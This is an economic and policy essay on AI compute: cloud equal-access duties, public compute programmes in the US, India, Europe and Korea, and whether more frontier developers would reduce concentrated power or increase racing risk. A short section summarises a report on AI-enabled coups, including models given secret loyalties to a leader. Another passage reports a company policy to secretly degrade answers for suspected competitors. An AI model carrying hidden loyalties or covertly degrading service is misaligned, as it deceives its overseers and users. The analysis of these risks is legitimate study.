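Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and is equally likely to earn $16 billion over its life, if demand is strong, or $6 billion, if demand is weak. A company would build it because it would earn $11 billion on average. If a regulator capped its earnings at $12 billion, the average would fall to $9 billion and the company would not build it. The cap would still allow a $2 billion profit when demand is strong, but that would not make up for the equal chance of losing $4 billion.

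An equal-access duty alone would have a weaker effect, because it does not limit the price. The company could still earn $16 billion as long as it charged every comparable customer the same. But if $3 billion of that came from giving its own AI business first claim on scarce chips, the duty would cut its average earnings to $9.5 billion, and it would then build only if it could charge everyone more.

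Discourse Magazine's *How To Promote Greater Competition for Cloud Computing* (2025) argues generally against new rules that would limit cloud companies' ability to grow and innovate. In its view, regulators would promote competition better by encouraging investment and letting providers tailor their services.

Local telephone service seems at first to support the objection. While leasing was cheap, entrants leased heavily and built fairly little. Between the end of 2000 and the end of 2003, they gained 12.3 million leased lines but only 1.8 million lines on their own wires. After cheap leasing began to disappear, the number of lines on their own wires grew faster, from 7.5 million in June 2004 to 11.7 million at the end of 2007.

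But all of that later growth came from cable companies, which already had wires into people's homes and had never needed to lease any. The other entrants' own lines fell from 4.1 million to 3.3 million. Some of this fall reflects the AT&T and MCI mergers, but there is no sign that companies that lost access to cheap leases built their own networks instead. These figures also cover only the entrants, so they can't show whether the established companies built less because they had to share.

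The gas pipelines are evidence on the other side. EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, reported that the competition that followed Order 636 had helped expand the pipeline system. Open access clearly did not stop investment. It is harder to say how much it helped, because US gas consumption rose by 17 percent between 1990 and 1996, and that growth in demand would have led companies to build more pipelines anyway.

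Local telephone networks that had to give every long-distance carrier equal access handled more than three times as many long-distance minutes at the end of 1997 as in late 1984, so their owners must have found the extra traffic worth carrying. The evidence from electricity is less certain, because four years after Order 888, FERC said it still had too little experience to judge the incentives for long-term investment.

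Supporters of sharing reply that a regulator can set prices high enough to pay for new capacity. In the data centre example, the company would break even if the regulator let it earn $14 billion when demand was strong. Order 888 similarly let utilities ask to charge for the cost of expanding their lines, and to recover earlier investments that they lost when customers used the new rules to leave. Claims for those lost investments turned out to cost little at the wholesale level, with only seven cases on record by 2000.

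The older system of electricity regulation guaranteed that utilities would recover their costs, so a utility that built an uneconomical power station could add the cost to its customers' bills. A cloud company with the same guarantee could build too many data centres and make AI developers pay for them.

A regulator would also find it harder to price chips than pipelines, because a pipeline lasts for decades and a chip may be out of date in a few years. To cover a $30,000 chip, the price has to include about 57 cents an hour if the chip is useful for six years, but $1.14 if it is useful for only three. If the regulator assumed six years and the chips were useful for half that long, the owner could be left with half their cost unrecovered and would be reluctant to buy the next generation.

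## Would public compute disperse power better?

An equal-access duty improves the terms for developers that can already pay for compute. Renting 4,000 H100s for a year at the $4.50 an hour that Google agreed to pay SpaceX costs about $158 million, and a fair price doesn't help a university or startup that can't afford that. With public compute, the government pays some or all of the bill and decides who gets the capacity. This can help developers that can't pay, but it also lets the government turn away any developer it doesn't want to support.

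Davies and Vipra (2025) interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts for *Computing Commons*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, and sorted public compute into four types. Governments may run general-purpose supercomputers for science, build machines specifically for AI, fund networks of small local data centres, or subsidise customers of private clouds. Most of the programmes they studied mainly serve researchers.

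A subsidy is the closest of these to an equal-access duty, because the user still has to buy from a cloud company. If the state pays 40 percent of the bill, the user can buy 1.67 times as much compute with the same money. An equal-access duty that ended a 25 percent surcharge would let the user buy only 1.25 times as much. But the subsidy doesn't help a developer that can't pay the other 60 percent.

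### The National AI Research Resource

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the White House science office launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. American researchers, students, nonprofits and small businesses can apply for time on federal supercomputers, and for cloud credits and AI tools that companies donate. Davies and Vipra put the pilot's funding at $30 million from the government and $80 million from companies. According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, the pilot has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students in all 50 states.

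The projects NSF highlights are scientific. One team is training a model to recognise crop pests, using 134 million pictures with descriptions. Another is automating the planning of radiation treatment for cervical cancer, and a third tested whether attackers could make AI coding assistants insert malicious code. These projects may be very valuable, but none of the teams is trying to build a general model that could compete with OpenAI's.

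The pilot was also far too small for that. CSET estimated in 2024 that its initial machines had the capacity of about 5,000 H100s. Nearly 88 percent came from Summit, an old supercomputer due to close that October, and the other machines together had the capacity of only about 600 H100s, although partners were adding more. Nagar and Eaves (2025), in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, still used the 5,000 figure ten months after Summit's planned closure, and thought even that was probably too little for the country's researchers.

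Other scientific work used much of this capacity. CSET calculated that the hours set aside for AI projects would allow at most 3.2 × 10²⁴ calculations if the hardware ran at full speed. This is a little over half of Epoch AI's estimate for training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and about 5 percent of its speculative estimate for GPT-5. Many projects shared those hours, so no team had close to the total.

In 2026, when the NAIRR pilot had supported more than 800 projects, NSF began to make NAIRR permanent by setting up an operations centre. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre will run the national portal, coordinate the organisations that supply computing, and train users. A permanent centre should help researchers plan ahead, but NSF announced no new chips with it.

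NAIRR could still disperse power indirectly. Students who use it may later start companies, and academics with their own compute can study AI systems without asking a developer for help. NAIRR was never meant to produce a new frontier developer, and it probably won't.

### India's subsidised chips

India designed its programme partly to produce new models. The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees, or about $1.2 billion, over five years. The breakdown given to the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament, implies that about 44 percent of the budget is for compute and 2 percent for datasets.

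India's government invites bids from data centre companies, including Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta, and pays part of the bill when an approved user rents their chips, rather than buying chips itself. PIB's *Democratising AI in India* (2026), a government paper, advertises more than 38,000 GPUs at 65 rupees an hour, roughly 75 US cents.

That price is an average that includes weaker chips. Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025) reports that users paid 92 rupees, or about $1.06, for an hour on an H100. The website veda.ng lists a lowest bid of 153 rupees for an on-demand H100, which a 40 percent subsidy would reduce to almost exactly what users paid.

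Sarvam AI, a startup in Bengaluru, won the largest award. Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs* reports that the company got a subsidy of 987 million rupees, about $11 million, to use 4,096 H100s for six months. Press reports cited by veda.ng put the total cost at 2.47 billion rupees, of which the subsidy covers 40 percent.

This was a lot of compute for a startup. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, 4,096 H100s could do the calculations for Kimi K2.5 in about six weeks, but they would need more than 15 months to reach the speculative figure for GPT-5. Sarvam also needed compute for experiments. If it used between 10 and 23 percent of its hours for final training runs, as OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax did, those runs would have used between 2.6 × 10²⁴ and 5.9 × 10²⁴ calculations. The top of that range is about what Kimi K2.5 took.

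In July 2026, the IT minister listed Sarvam's 30-billion- and 105-billion-parameter models among India's notable models, but they do not put India at the frontier. Sarvam promised to release its models under permissive licences, so they must be further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in December 2026.

Public compute may give India more independence. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) notes that private developers are unlikely to support many of India's languages. A government office that needs a model to answer questions in one of those languages may care more about having an Indian supplier than having the world's strongest model.

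Compute was probably not all that held Indian developers back. *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) quotes Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, as saying that "50,000 H100s will not save you if you have a thin training corpus". He also said India was short of frontier researchers. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that the government should spend more on data because compute gets cheaper anyway. Reaching a given level of ability does get cheaper, but GPU rental prices rose in 2026, so waiting would not have helped a developer that needed chips that year. The argument for spending more than 2 percent on data is stronger.

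### How many of India's chips were in use?

telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) reported in March that users were running only a fifth of the GPUs. It blamed slow deployment, slow allocation and users' shortage of money. The detailed figures come from a letter from IndiaAI to its suppliers, which the Economic Times reported and veda.ng relays. Suppliers had committed 33,099 GPUs, IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of them to users, and users were running 7,418, or 22 percent.

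The larger totals that ministers gave parliament neither confirm nor contradict the figure of 22 percent, because they measure something else. In March 2026 a junior IT minister told the Lok Sabha, the lower house, that the mission had "onboarded" 38,231 GPUs and approved 190 projects, according to IANS (2026). An onboarded GPU is one that a supplier has agreed to provide, whether or not anyone uses it. In July the government reported 237 projects and about 9.3 million approved GPU-hours, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

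The approved hours would keep 38,231 GPUs busy for only about ten days, or 7,418 GPUs for about 52 days. The official total may leave out some of the largest awards, because the 4,096 GPUs promised to Sarvam would use 17.9 million hours in six months, almost twice what the government reported for all 237 projects. Sarvam may also have used fewer chips than it was promised. Either way, the parliamentary figures are no evidence that most of the 38,000 GPUs were busy.

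IndiaAI also seems to have started slowly. By 9 February 2026, it had received about 4 billion rupees, less than 4 percent of its five-year budget, according to a parliamentary answer that veda.ng cites. ThePrint reports that a parliamentary committee criticised funding gaps and slow spending in the ministry's technology programmes, including IndiaAI.

By October a senior official had admitted to Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now" (*Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026). The government has agreed to let suppliers sell their compute anywhere in the world. Under changed terms for its latest bidding round, it will also buy five years of time on 10,000 new GPUs to give to users as they apply. The exact share of GPUs in use is still uncertain, but the critics were right that it was low.

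India had idle chips in a year when developers elsewhere could not get enough. This may be partly because the subsidy left users paying most of the cost. The rules also made the chips less useful. Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant, told Singh that a seven-day limit on leases created a real risk for companies adapting existing models. A company whose training run takes ten days could lose its chips before the run finishes.

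### Europe and South Korea

Europe's main programme, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, gives researchers free use of its supercomputers. Its budget is about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, according to Nagar and Eaves. Companies can also apply if they agree to publish their results, which spreads knowledge but would put off a developer that wants to keep its methods secret. Nagar and Eaves report plans for 15 "AI Factories" by 2026, which combine supercomputers with support for startups and would triple EuroHPC's capacity for AI.

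EuroHPC's largest machine, JUPITER, opened in Germany in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips of roughly the H100's power. An earlier EuroHPC machine, Leonardo in Italy, helped Mistral, Europe's best-known AI company, in a small way. Mistral thanked Leonardo's operators for their resources and help when it released its first model in 2023. It had already raised €105 million privately, so it might well have succeeded without them.

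South Korea concentrated its support on a few teams. In August 2025 its science ministry selected five, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Upstage, and offered them chips and data to build models that could reach 95 percent of the performance of the world's best. It planned to drop the weaker teams in stages. In January 2026 it dropped NC AI and Naver Cloud. The ministry decided that Naver's model was not independent enough because it used a component from Alibaba's Qwen models.

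By late 2026 neither programme had produced a model that ranked with the strongest from the United States and China. Korea's contest is still young, and a team that gets more chips as others leave could improve quickly. But the Korean teams include some of the country's largest technology companies, which could already buy Nvidia's best chips, so public support for them adds to private money more than it replaces it.

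### What one frontier developer would cost

These programmes have very little compute compared with a leading developer. The table compares them with the roughly 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

| Public capacity | Approximate H100-equivalents | Fraction of OpenAI's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam's award | 4,096 | 1/425 |
| NAIRR pilot, including Summit | 5,000 | 1/350 |
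| JUPITER | 24,000 | 1/70 |
| All IndiaAI GPUs, if each equalled an H100 | 38,231 | 1/45 |

A government could support a frontier developer with less compute than OpenAI has. SpaceXAI's fleet, the smallest of the five leading ones, had about 620,000 H100-equivalents. If a publicly supported developer needed half that many for research and used its own revenue to pay for the chips that serve its customers, the state would have to provide about 310,000.

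At $4.50 an hour, these chips would cost $12.2 billion a year. At 140 rupees an hour, a typical winning bid for an H100 in India, they would cost about $4.4 billion, but no supplier has offered nearly that many chips at that price. IndiaAI's entire five-year budget would pay for about three months at the Indian price. EuroHPC's seven-year budget would pay for about eight months at $4.50 an hour.

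Buying the chips could be cheaper in the long run, but the state would need the money sooner. At $30,000 each, 310,000 chips would cost $9.3 billion, excluding buildings, networking and electricity. If they were useful for only three years, the state would then have to replace them.

Compute is also less than half the cost of research. It made up 8/19 of OpenAI's R&D costs in 2025. At the same share, a public developer's whole research programme would cost $29 billion a year at the higher compute price, or about $10 billion at the lower one. The higher figure is more than NASA's annual budget. A rich country could afford it, but it would be one of that country's largest research programmes and would support only one developer.

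The cost would also grow. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in 2025, so a public developer that stayed at 310,000 H100-equivalents would soon fall behind. Governments usually set research budgets years in advance, but a frontier developer may need several times as much money the next year.

Supporting a follower is much cheaper at first. MiniMax and Z.ai together spent less than about $700 million on compute in 2025, an amount many governments could afford.

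Governments must also choose between spreading their chips widely and concentrating them. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India told Singh that India should give its subsidised GPUs to a few deserving users, because scale is such a large advantage in frontier AI. Subbarao would instead start with basic allocations for researchers and promising startups, then give startups more if they got good results. The 310,000 H100-equivalents that might support one frontier developer could provide 75 awards as large as Sarvam's. Balaji's approach is clearly better for adding a frontier developer. Subbarao's would probably produce more useful research and give the government more evidence about which teams deserve a larger award.

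### Who would run the machines?

Sitaraman and Parek argue for a "public option", AI resources that the government funds and runs, and that exist alongside private ones. They argue that it could serve needs that companies neglect, give customers an alternative and build government expertise. Japan's ABCI system, for example, is open to companies as well as public researchers. Sitaraman and Parek think contracting with private companies is faster, but warn that it can strengthen the companies that already dominate. They classify NAIRR as contracting because it relies heavily on donations from companies such as Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic.

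Glenn Lockwood, who worked in government supercomputing before moving to the AI industry, doubts that governments can build and run public AI well. His *A critique of the call for public AI* responds to an earlier Vanderbilt paper that proposed public chips, data centres and models. His main objection is that few AI experts will work for government pay in a slow bureaucracy, and that raising salaries would solve only part of the problem. He also considers government supercomputers much less reliable than commercial ones. He says he would love to see a leading government machine train a trillion-parameter model to completion, instead of running a few steps and publishing a paper about it.

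Lockwood also asks what would happen to a public data centre when Congress fails to pass a budget. At $4.50 an hour each, 310,000 idle H100-equivalents would waste about $33 million a day. A developer in the middle of a large training run would also fall behind its competitors.

Lockwood's concerns about operating skill have some support. Subbarao pointed to past failures at AIRAWAT, an Indian public supercomputer for AI, and said that running machines reliably was harder than building them. Davies and Vipra report that some people regard the British supercomputer ARCHER2 as a bad bet because it has no GPUs and is poorly suited to AI. Still, these examples don't show that governments can't run AI machines. Lockwood himself praises American science agencies' long record of providing computing through contractors and industry partnerships.

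His objections apply most strongly to a government that tries to build its own frontier model. They matter less if the government pays for chips and leaves training to a private lab, as India did with Sarvam. A private lab can offer researchers shares and market salaries, and a commercial data centre can keep the machines running.

The more a government relies on private companies for public compute, the more of its money goes to companies that may already be dominant. Davies and Vipra warn that cloud subsidies can end up "simply subsidising incumbent companies". A public programme that rented 310,000 H100-equivalents from Amazon would add a developer, but it would also make Amazon richer and give it another dependent customer.

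India has partly avoided this by using domestic suppliers. Many of them are much smaller than Amazon, and public contracts could help them become independent alternatives for other customers. But at least 77 percent of the 18,693 GPUs that the government approved in its first bidding round were Nvidia H100s or H200s. Sitaraman and Parek explain that the designers of Britain's public AI programme chose Intel chips for one supercomputer, Dawn, because they did not want to depend on Nvidia's software. This choice helps competition among chip makers, but users may have to rewrite programs built for Nvidia's chips.

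### The state as gatekeeper

A developer with a legal right to equal access can complain to a regulator or sue if a cloud company mistreats it. A developer that relies on public compute usually has only an award, which the government can decline to renew. This gives officials power over what the developer builds and publishes, even if they never openly threaten to end the award.

Suppose a lab uses 10,000 chips and the government provides 8,000 of them. If ministers complain that the model criticises them too often, the lab's managers know they could lose four-fifths of their compute at the next review. A lab that got only 1,000 of its 10,000 chips from the government could resist much more easily. So the compute awards that most help a poor developer compete also give the government the most influence over it.

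Governments already shape the field through these choices. In India, 78 of the 190 projects approved by March 2026 were with government bodies, according to IANS. The state may also take a stake of 1 to 2 percent in Sarvam in return for its subsidised chips, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission*. A stake that small would give the state few votes, and its control over the next award probably matters more. In South Korea, Naver lost its place in the programme because of the ministry's ruling on what counts as an independent model. Such a rule is reasonable for a sovereign AI project, but it means that a developer's place can depend on how a ministry defines a term.

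A change of government can also cut off public compute, even without a dispute. Britain's government paused a supercomputer project worth about £900 million after the 2024 election, then announced new plans for public computing the following January. A startup might not survive a delay of a few months, though a university could postpone an experiment for that long.

Davies and Vipra recommend that independent boards allocate public compute, using published criteria and strict conflict-of-interest rules. They also suggest a waiting period before officials can take jobs with companies they have dealt with. Longer awards would help too, because a developer with three years of guaranteed chips has less to fear from the current minister. But guarantees make it harder for the government to move chips to a better team.

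Another safeguard is to have more than one funder. The European Union and its member states share the cost of EuroHPC equally, and member states control part of the allocation, so a researcher rejected by one funder may still get time from another. In the United States, New York has its own research consortium, Empire AI. Neither EuroHPC nor Empire AI is large enough to support a frontier developer, and splitting a frontier-sized budget among several funders would make it harder to give any one team enough chips.

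A supporter of public compute could reply that private cloud companies are gatekeepers too, and that voters can't remove their managers. This is a good argument for having public compute as well as private clouds, since a developer that loses one supplier could turn to the other. But it works only if the developer can use either one, and a lab that can't afford commercial prices would still depend on the government.

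### Using the two together

Davies and Vipra think public compute should come with measures against market concentration, including fair-access rules and perhaps the separation of cloud and AI businesses. An equal-access duty would let public money buy more compute. If it ended a 25 percent surcharge, for example, a government voucher would buy a quarter more hours. The duty could also stop a cloud provider from serving its own AI partner ahead of voucher holders.

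Public compute would help developers that have a right to buy chips but can't afford them. Even with both policies, a frontier developer would be expensive to run. Even if the duty cut the price of compute by a fifth, the annual compute bill would fall only from $12.2 billion to about $9.8 billion. The table compares the likely effects of each policy, assuming other conditions stay as they were in 2026.

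| | Equal-access duty | Public compute | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the state | Mainly the cost of a regulator | About $1.2 billion over five years for a programme like India's, or $10 billion to $29 billion a year to support one frontier developer | The cost of both, but public money may buy more hours |
| Who gains most | Developers that can pay but get worse terms | Researchers, startups and labs that the state selects | Both groups, especially startups that use vouchers |
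| Effect on the number of frontier developers | Perhaps one or two more, from labs that already have good models | Probably none at today's scale, or perhaps one with frontier-sized funding | About the same as the duty alone, unless the state provides frontier-sized funding |
| Speed | Slow to pass and enforce, with further delay from existing contracts | About a year to choose the first recipients in India, and longer to build new machines | Public awards could begin before the duty takes effect |
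| Main risk | Scarce chips still go to the richest buyers | Idle chips and political favouritism | The state gains influence over both public and private supply |

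## Would more frontier developers mean less concentrated power?

Suppose an equal-access duty, perhaps together with public compute, raised the number of frontier developers from four to seven, though the evidence so far suggests it would add one or two at best. The fourth premise of the deconcentration argument is that power would then be less concentrated. Whether it would be depends partly on how much the new developers rely on the same companies as everyone else, and partly on what "power" means.

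### Seven developers, but how many owners?

Suppose each of the original four developers gets its compute from a different company, and all three newcomers rent from just one of those companies. If every developer uses the same amount of compute, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by developer falls from 2,500 to 1,429. But the index by owner of the machines rises from 2,500 to 3,878, because one company now hosts four of the seven developers.

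Under the duty, that company would still own the machines, earn money from every tenant and decide how many data centres to build. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* argues that power over infrastructure can be concentrated even when there is a variety of models. According to the paper, this power is most worrying when people need a service, can't easily replace the provider, and can't see how it makes decisions or get them reviewed. A regulator enforcing equal access could make those decisions easier to see and review, but the provider would be as hard to replace as before.

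Anthropic's lease of SpaceX's data centre shows what such dependence can look like. Elon Musk posted that SpaceX reserved the right to take back the compute if a customer's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) noted that the formal press release did not include this condition. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, the programmer Willison (2026) assumed that Musk would decide what counts as harm, and called the arrangement a new kind of supply chain risk for Anthropic. An equal-access law would probably also have to let providers cut off dangerous customers, so it would need to have someone other than the provider decide which customers are dangerous.

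The seven might also share a chip supplier, an investor or a government. If they all trained on Nvidia chips, a change in Nvidia's prices or delivery schedule would affect every one of them. An investor with shares in three of them would gain less from a price war among the three. If all seven were American, a single U.S. government order could bind them all. A newcomer with its own customers and several unrelated suppliers would therefore disperse power more than three newcomers that depended on one cloud company.

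### Prices, information, states and research

More developers would most reliably reduce power over prices. In the simple Cournot model used earlier, four equal firms would charge $4 for a service that costs them $3 to provide, and seven would charge $3.50. Newcomers with only a few percent of the market each would probably lower the price much less.

Power over information would change less. A developer whose chatbot answers hundreds of millions of people can influence what they believe about an election or a war. Someone who distrusts that chatbot would have more alternatives, but people often can't tell when an answer is slanted, and many would keep using the most popular product.

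A government that relies on one AI company may be unable to discipline it. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, warns that a monopoly at any layer of the industry could weaken the US government's power to protect national security if a provider became too big to fail. With seven suppliers, a defence ministry could drop one that behaved badly, but it could also drop one that refused an improper request and ask another. Some of the power developers lost would therefore pass to the state, which might already have a lot.

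In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Konwinski worries that a few companies increasingly decide who can work at the frontier of AI research and which lines of research they may follow. In 2026, for example, Anthropic adopted a policy that could secretly worsen its product's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing model, but reversed it after researchers objected. Three more frontier labs would give researchers more employers and more chances to get an unusual idea funded. But labs that catch up by copying the leaders' methods would add less variety than you would expect from their number.

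### Rivals as a check on a seizure of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how a small group could use AI to take control of a country. Coup plotters have usually needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and widespread refusal could defeat them. If AI systems could do the work of those soldiers and officials, the plotters would need far fewer people.

The report describes three main dangers. A leader could replace human staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone who helps build a model could give it a secret loyalty, which it would keep after a government or army began using it. A small group could have exclusive access to AI that was much better than anyone else's at tasks such as hacking, military planning or weapons design.

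More frontier developers would help most against the risk of one company having exclusive access to the most capable models. If managers at one of seven companies tried to use their model to seize power, the government could defend itself with comparable models from the other six. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that having several projects would remove much of the concern about a single dominant one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively concludes that merging Western projects to build AGI (AI about as capable as people across most tasks) would be bad because it would concentrate power, but it calls the overall question very unclear. Both pieces compare one project with several, so they give more reason to stop four developers from becoming one than to increase the number to seven.

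Extra developers offer less protection against secret loyalties. If an army relies on one company's model, a hidden loyalty in that model is dangerous however many competitors the company has. And a president who wanted AI that would help with a coup would need only one willing supplier. If each developer had an independent 10 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one would agree would rise from 34 percent with four developers to 52 percent with seven. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing models for secret loyalties and giving several parties access to the most powerful systems, safeguards a country could adopt with any number of developers.

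### A model of racing

If there were more developers, they might also take more risks with safety in order to win. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

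A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the others. A team with an e of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an e of 1 considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives:

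s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

When more teams compete, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from making its own AI dangerous. It still gains just as much from moving ahead of its rivals, so it chooses less safety.

The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 2. At that value, abandoning all precautions helps a team in the race as much as raising its capability by half of the full range.

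| What each team knows | Four teams, enmity 1 | Seven teams, enmity 1 | Seven teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 50% | 71% | 43% |
| Only its own capability | 60% | 75% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 61% | 75% | 55% |

In this model, going from four developers to seven makes a disaster more likely in every row, but halving their enmity, or how much they mind a rival's success, lowers the risk by more than the three extra teams raise it.

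Extra teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters enough compared with skimping on safety (µ). In that case the weaker teams take the risks, and adding teams makes it less likely that a weak one wins. But with an enmity of 0.5, going from four teams to seven helps only when µ is above about 6.4, where the chance of disaster is already less than half a percent.

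Adding competitors is also dangerous in newer models. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed. An equal-access duty resembles this case because it adds no chips. If there are few enough firms, giving each one more resources can make AI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. Above a critical number of firms, giving each one more makes a disaster more likely. Past that point, firms expect AGI to do them more harm than good. They still race because, as Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a catastrophe would hurt a firm even if it had dropped out, so it may as well try to win.

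In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) illustrates how the chance of catastrophe changes with the number of racing labs. Gan assumes a 75 percent chance that three labs cause a catastrophe while AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. This assumption comes from an AI Futures Project scenario, and Gan does not present it as an estimate of the real risk. In this illustration, the chance is 53 percent with two labs and 81 percent with four.

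In Gan's main version, four labs already put all the compute they can into capability research, so three more could not make them race harder, and the chance would stay at 81 percent. That version assumes that extra labs add to the total danger only by speeding up the race. If each new lab brings its own danger, Gan's equations give about 83 percent for four labs and 91 percent for seven, even though each of the seven races less hard. So if existing developers are already going nearly as fast as they can, most of the extra danger comes from having more places where something can go wrong.

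### Do more rivals have to race?

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses its level of safety without being able to respond to the others, but real developers watch one another for years. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that each decide when to stop advancing a dangerous technology for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. Beyond that point, a firm whose rival has stopped would choose to stop too, so either firm can stop first and expect the other to follow. Their argument extends to more than two firms.

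Information therefore has nearly opposite effects in the two models. Knowing the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In Fudenberg and Koh's, seeing a rival stop makes it safer for a firm to stop too, although faster detection can sometimes tempt a firm to wait for its rival to stop first. But if each firm thinks the other may well be a "crazy type" that never stops, every outcome of that model ends in disaster. In a related model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms are less able to hold back when they can hide what they have built until they release it.

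Trust is harder to maintain in a larger group. If a developer thinks each rival has an independent 95 percent chance of being willing to stop when the others do, it can be 86 percent sure that three rivals are all willing, but only 74 percent sure that six are. The newcomers may also be the most reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race, and found that falling behind drove the unsafe choices. A newcomer that has barely reached the frontier is more likely to be behind, though a company's managers may act differently from people in an experiment.

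Another reply is that winning matters less than these models assume. An article in Lawfare argues that AI competition has no finish line, that rivals quickly copy new knowledge, and that AI products have few network effects to keep the first company ahead. If this is right, developers have less reason to take risks. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe with three labs falls from 75 to 12 percent if arriving earlier doesn't improve a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize.

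The case against having more developers is strongest while governments leave the pace of development to the companies. If a binding speed limit applied equally to every lab and maximised their combined profits, Gan's figure would be 6 percent, and in the main version of the model the number of labs would not matter. The current agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it in September 2026, committing to safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties and does not limit speed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says there is limited evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work in the long term.

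### More models to steal or misuse

Each developer has to protect its models from spies and criminals. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of having its best model stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 19 percent with four developers and 30 percent with seven. A newcomer with less money might also spend less on security. Newcomers that rented from an experienced cloud company could be better protected, but one break-in there might expose several models.

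Forethought is unsure whether fewer projects would be more secure overall. A single project would have more resources for security, but it might provoke larger attacks and have just as many components to protect.

Someone who wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon can go to whichever developer has the weakest safeguards. CNAS warns that a more decentralised market could make it harder to control access to powerful AI and to agree on safety practices. Regulators could require the same minimum safeguards from everyone, but they would have to inspect seven companies instead of four.

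### Would seven last?

The leaders' growing share of compute could squeeze the newcomers out. In the earlier Epoch AI illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic go from 20 to about 80 percent of the world's AI compute in five years, because they quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. If the other five developers then split the remaining 20 percent equally and nobody else used any, each would have 4 percent, a tenth of each leader's share.

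Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and the result depends heavily on how much faster the leaders' compute grows than the total. If it grew only 10 percent faster, they would have 32 percent of the total after five years. They also couldn't outgrow the total forever. Once they used most of the world's compute, they could keep quadrupling their own only if the industry more than doubled its spending on chips and data centres every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. An equal-access duty would not stop the leaders' share from rising, because they could buy the extra compute at the same price as everyone else.

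Developers can also use their best models to speed up their own research, which could turn a short lead into a large one. In Gan's scenario, the most advanced AI makes research ten times as fast as it was at the start, with the same compute. A lab racing at full speed takes about 15 months to get halfway and three more to finish. A rival following the same path three months later would be halfway when the leader finished. By the same equations, a rival that started at the same time as the leader with a tenth of the compute would be about 15 percent of the way by then.

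These calculations leave out copying, which has so far helped followers stay within a few months of the leaders. Copying would help less if the leaders kept their strongest models for internal use, since nobody outside could train on their outputs. The possibilities in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* range from bottlenecks slowing the first project to build AGI until competitors catch up, to a burst of AI-driven progress large enough to make that project the world's government in practice. In the second case, having seven developers at the start would matter only if some were very close behind when the burst began.

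### Wide use instead of more developers

Power might spread further if many organisations could run good models than if a few more companies could build the best ones. A newspaper, city government or opposition party with its own copy of an open-weight model can use it without the developer's permission. Even if the model is a few months behind the frontier, it is good enough for most of these organisations' work.

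Running such a model costs far less than building a new one. At the $4.50 an hour used earlier, an organisation could rent 100 H100-equivalents for about $3.9 million a year. A thousand such organisations would need 100,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1 percent of the compute operating at the end of 2025. These users, like the companies that serve open-weight models, would probably gain more from an equal-access duty than would-be frontier developers.

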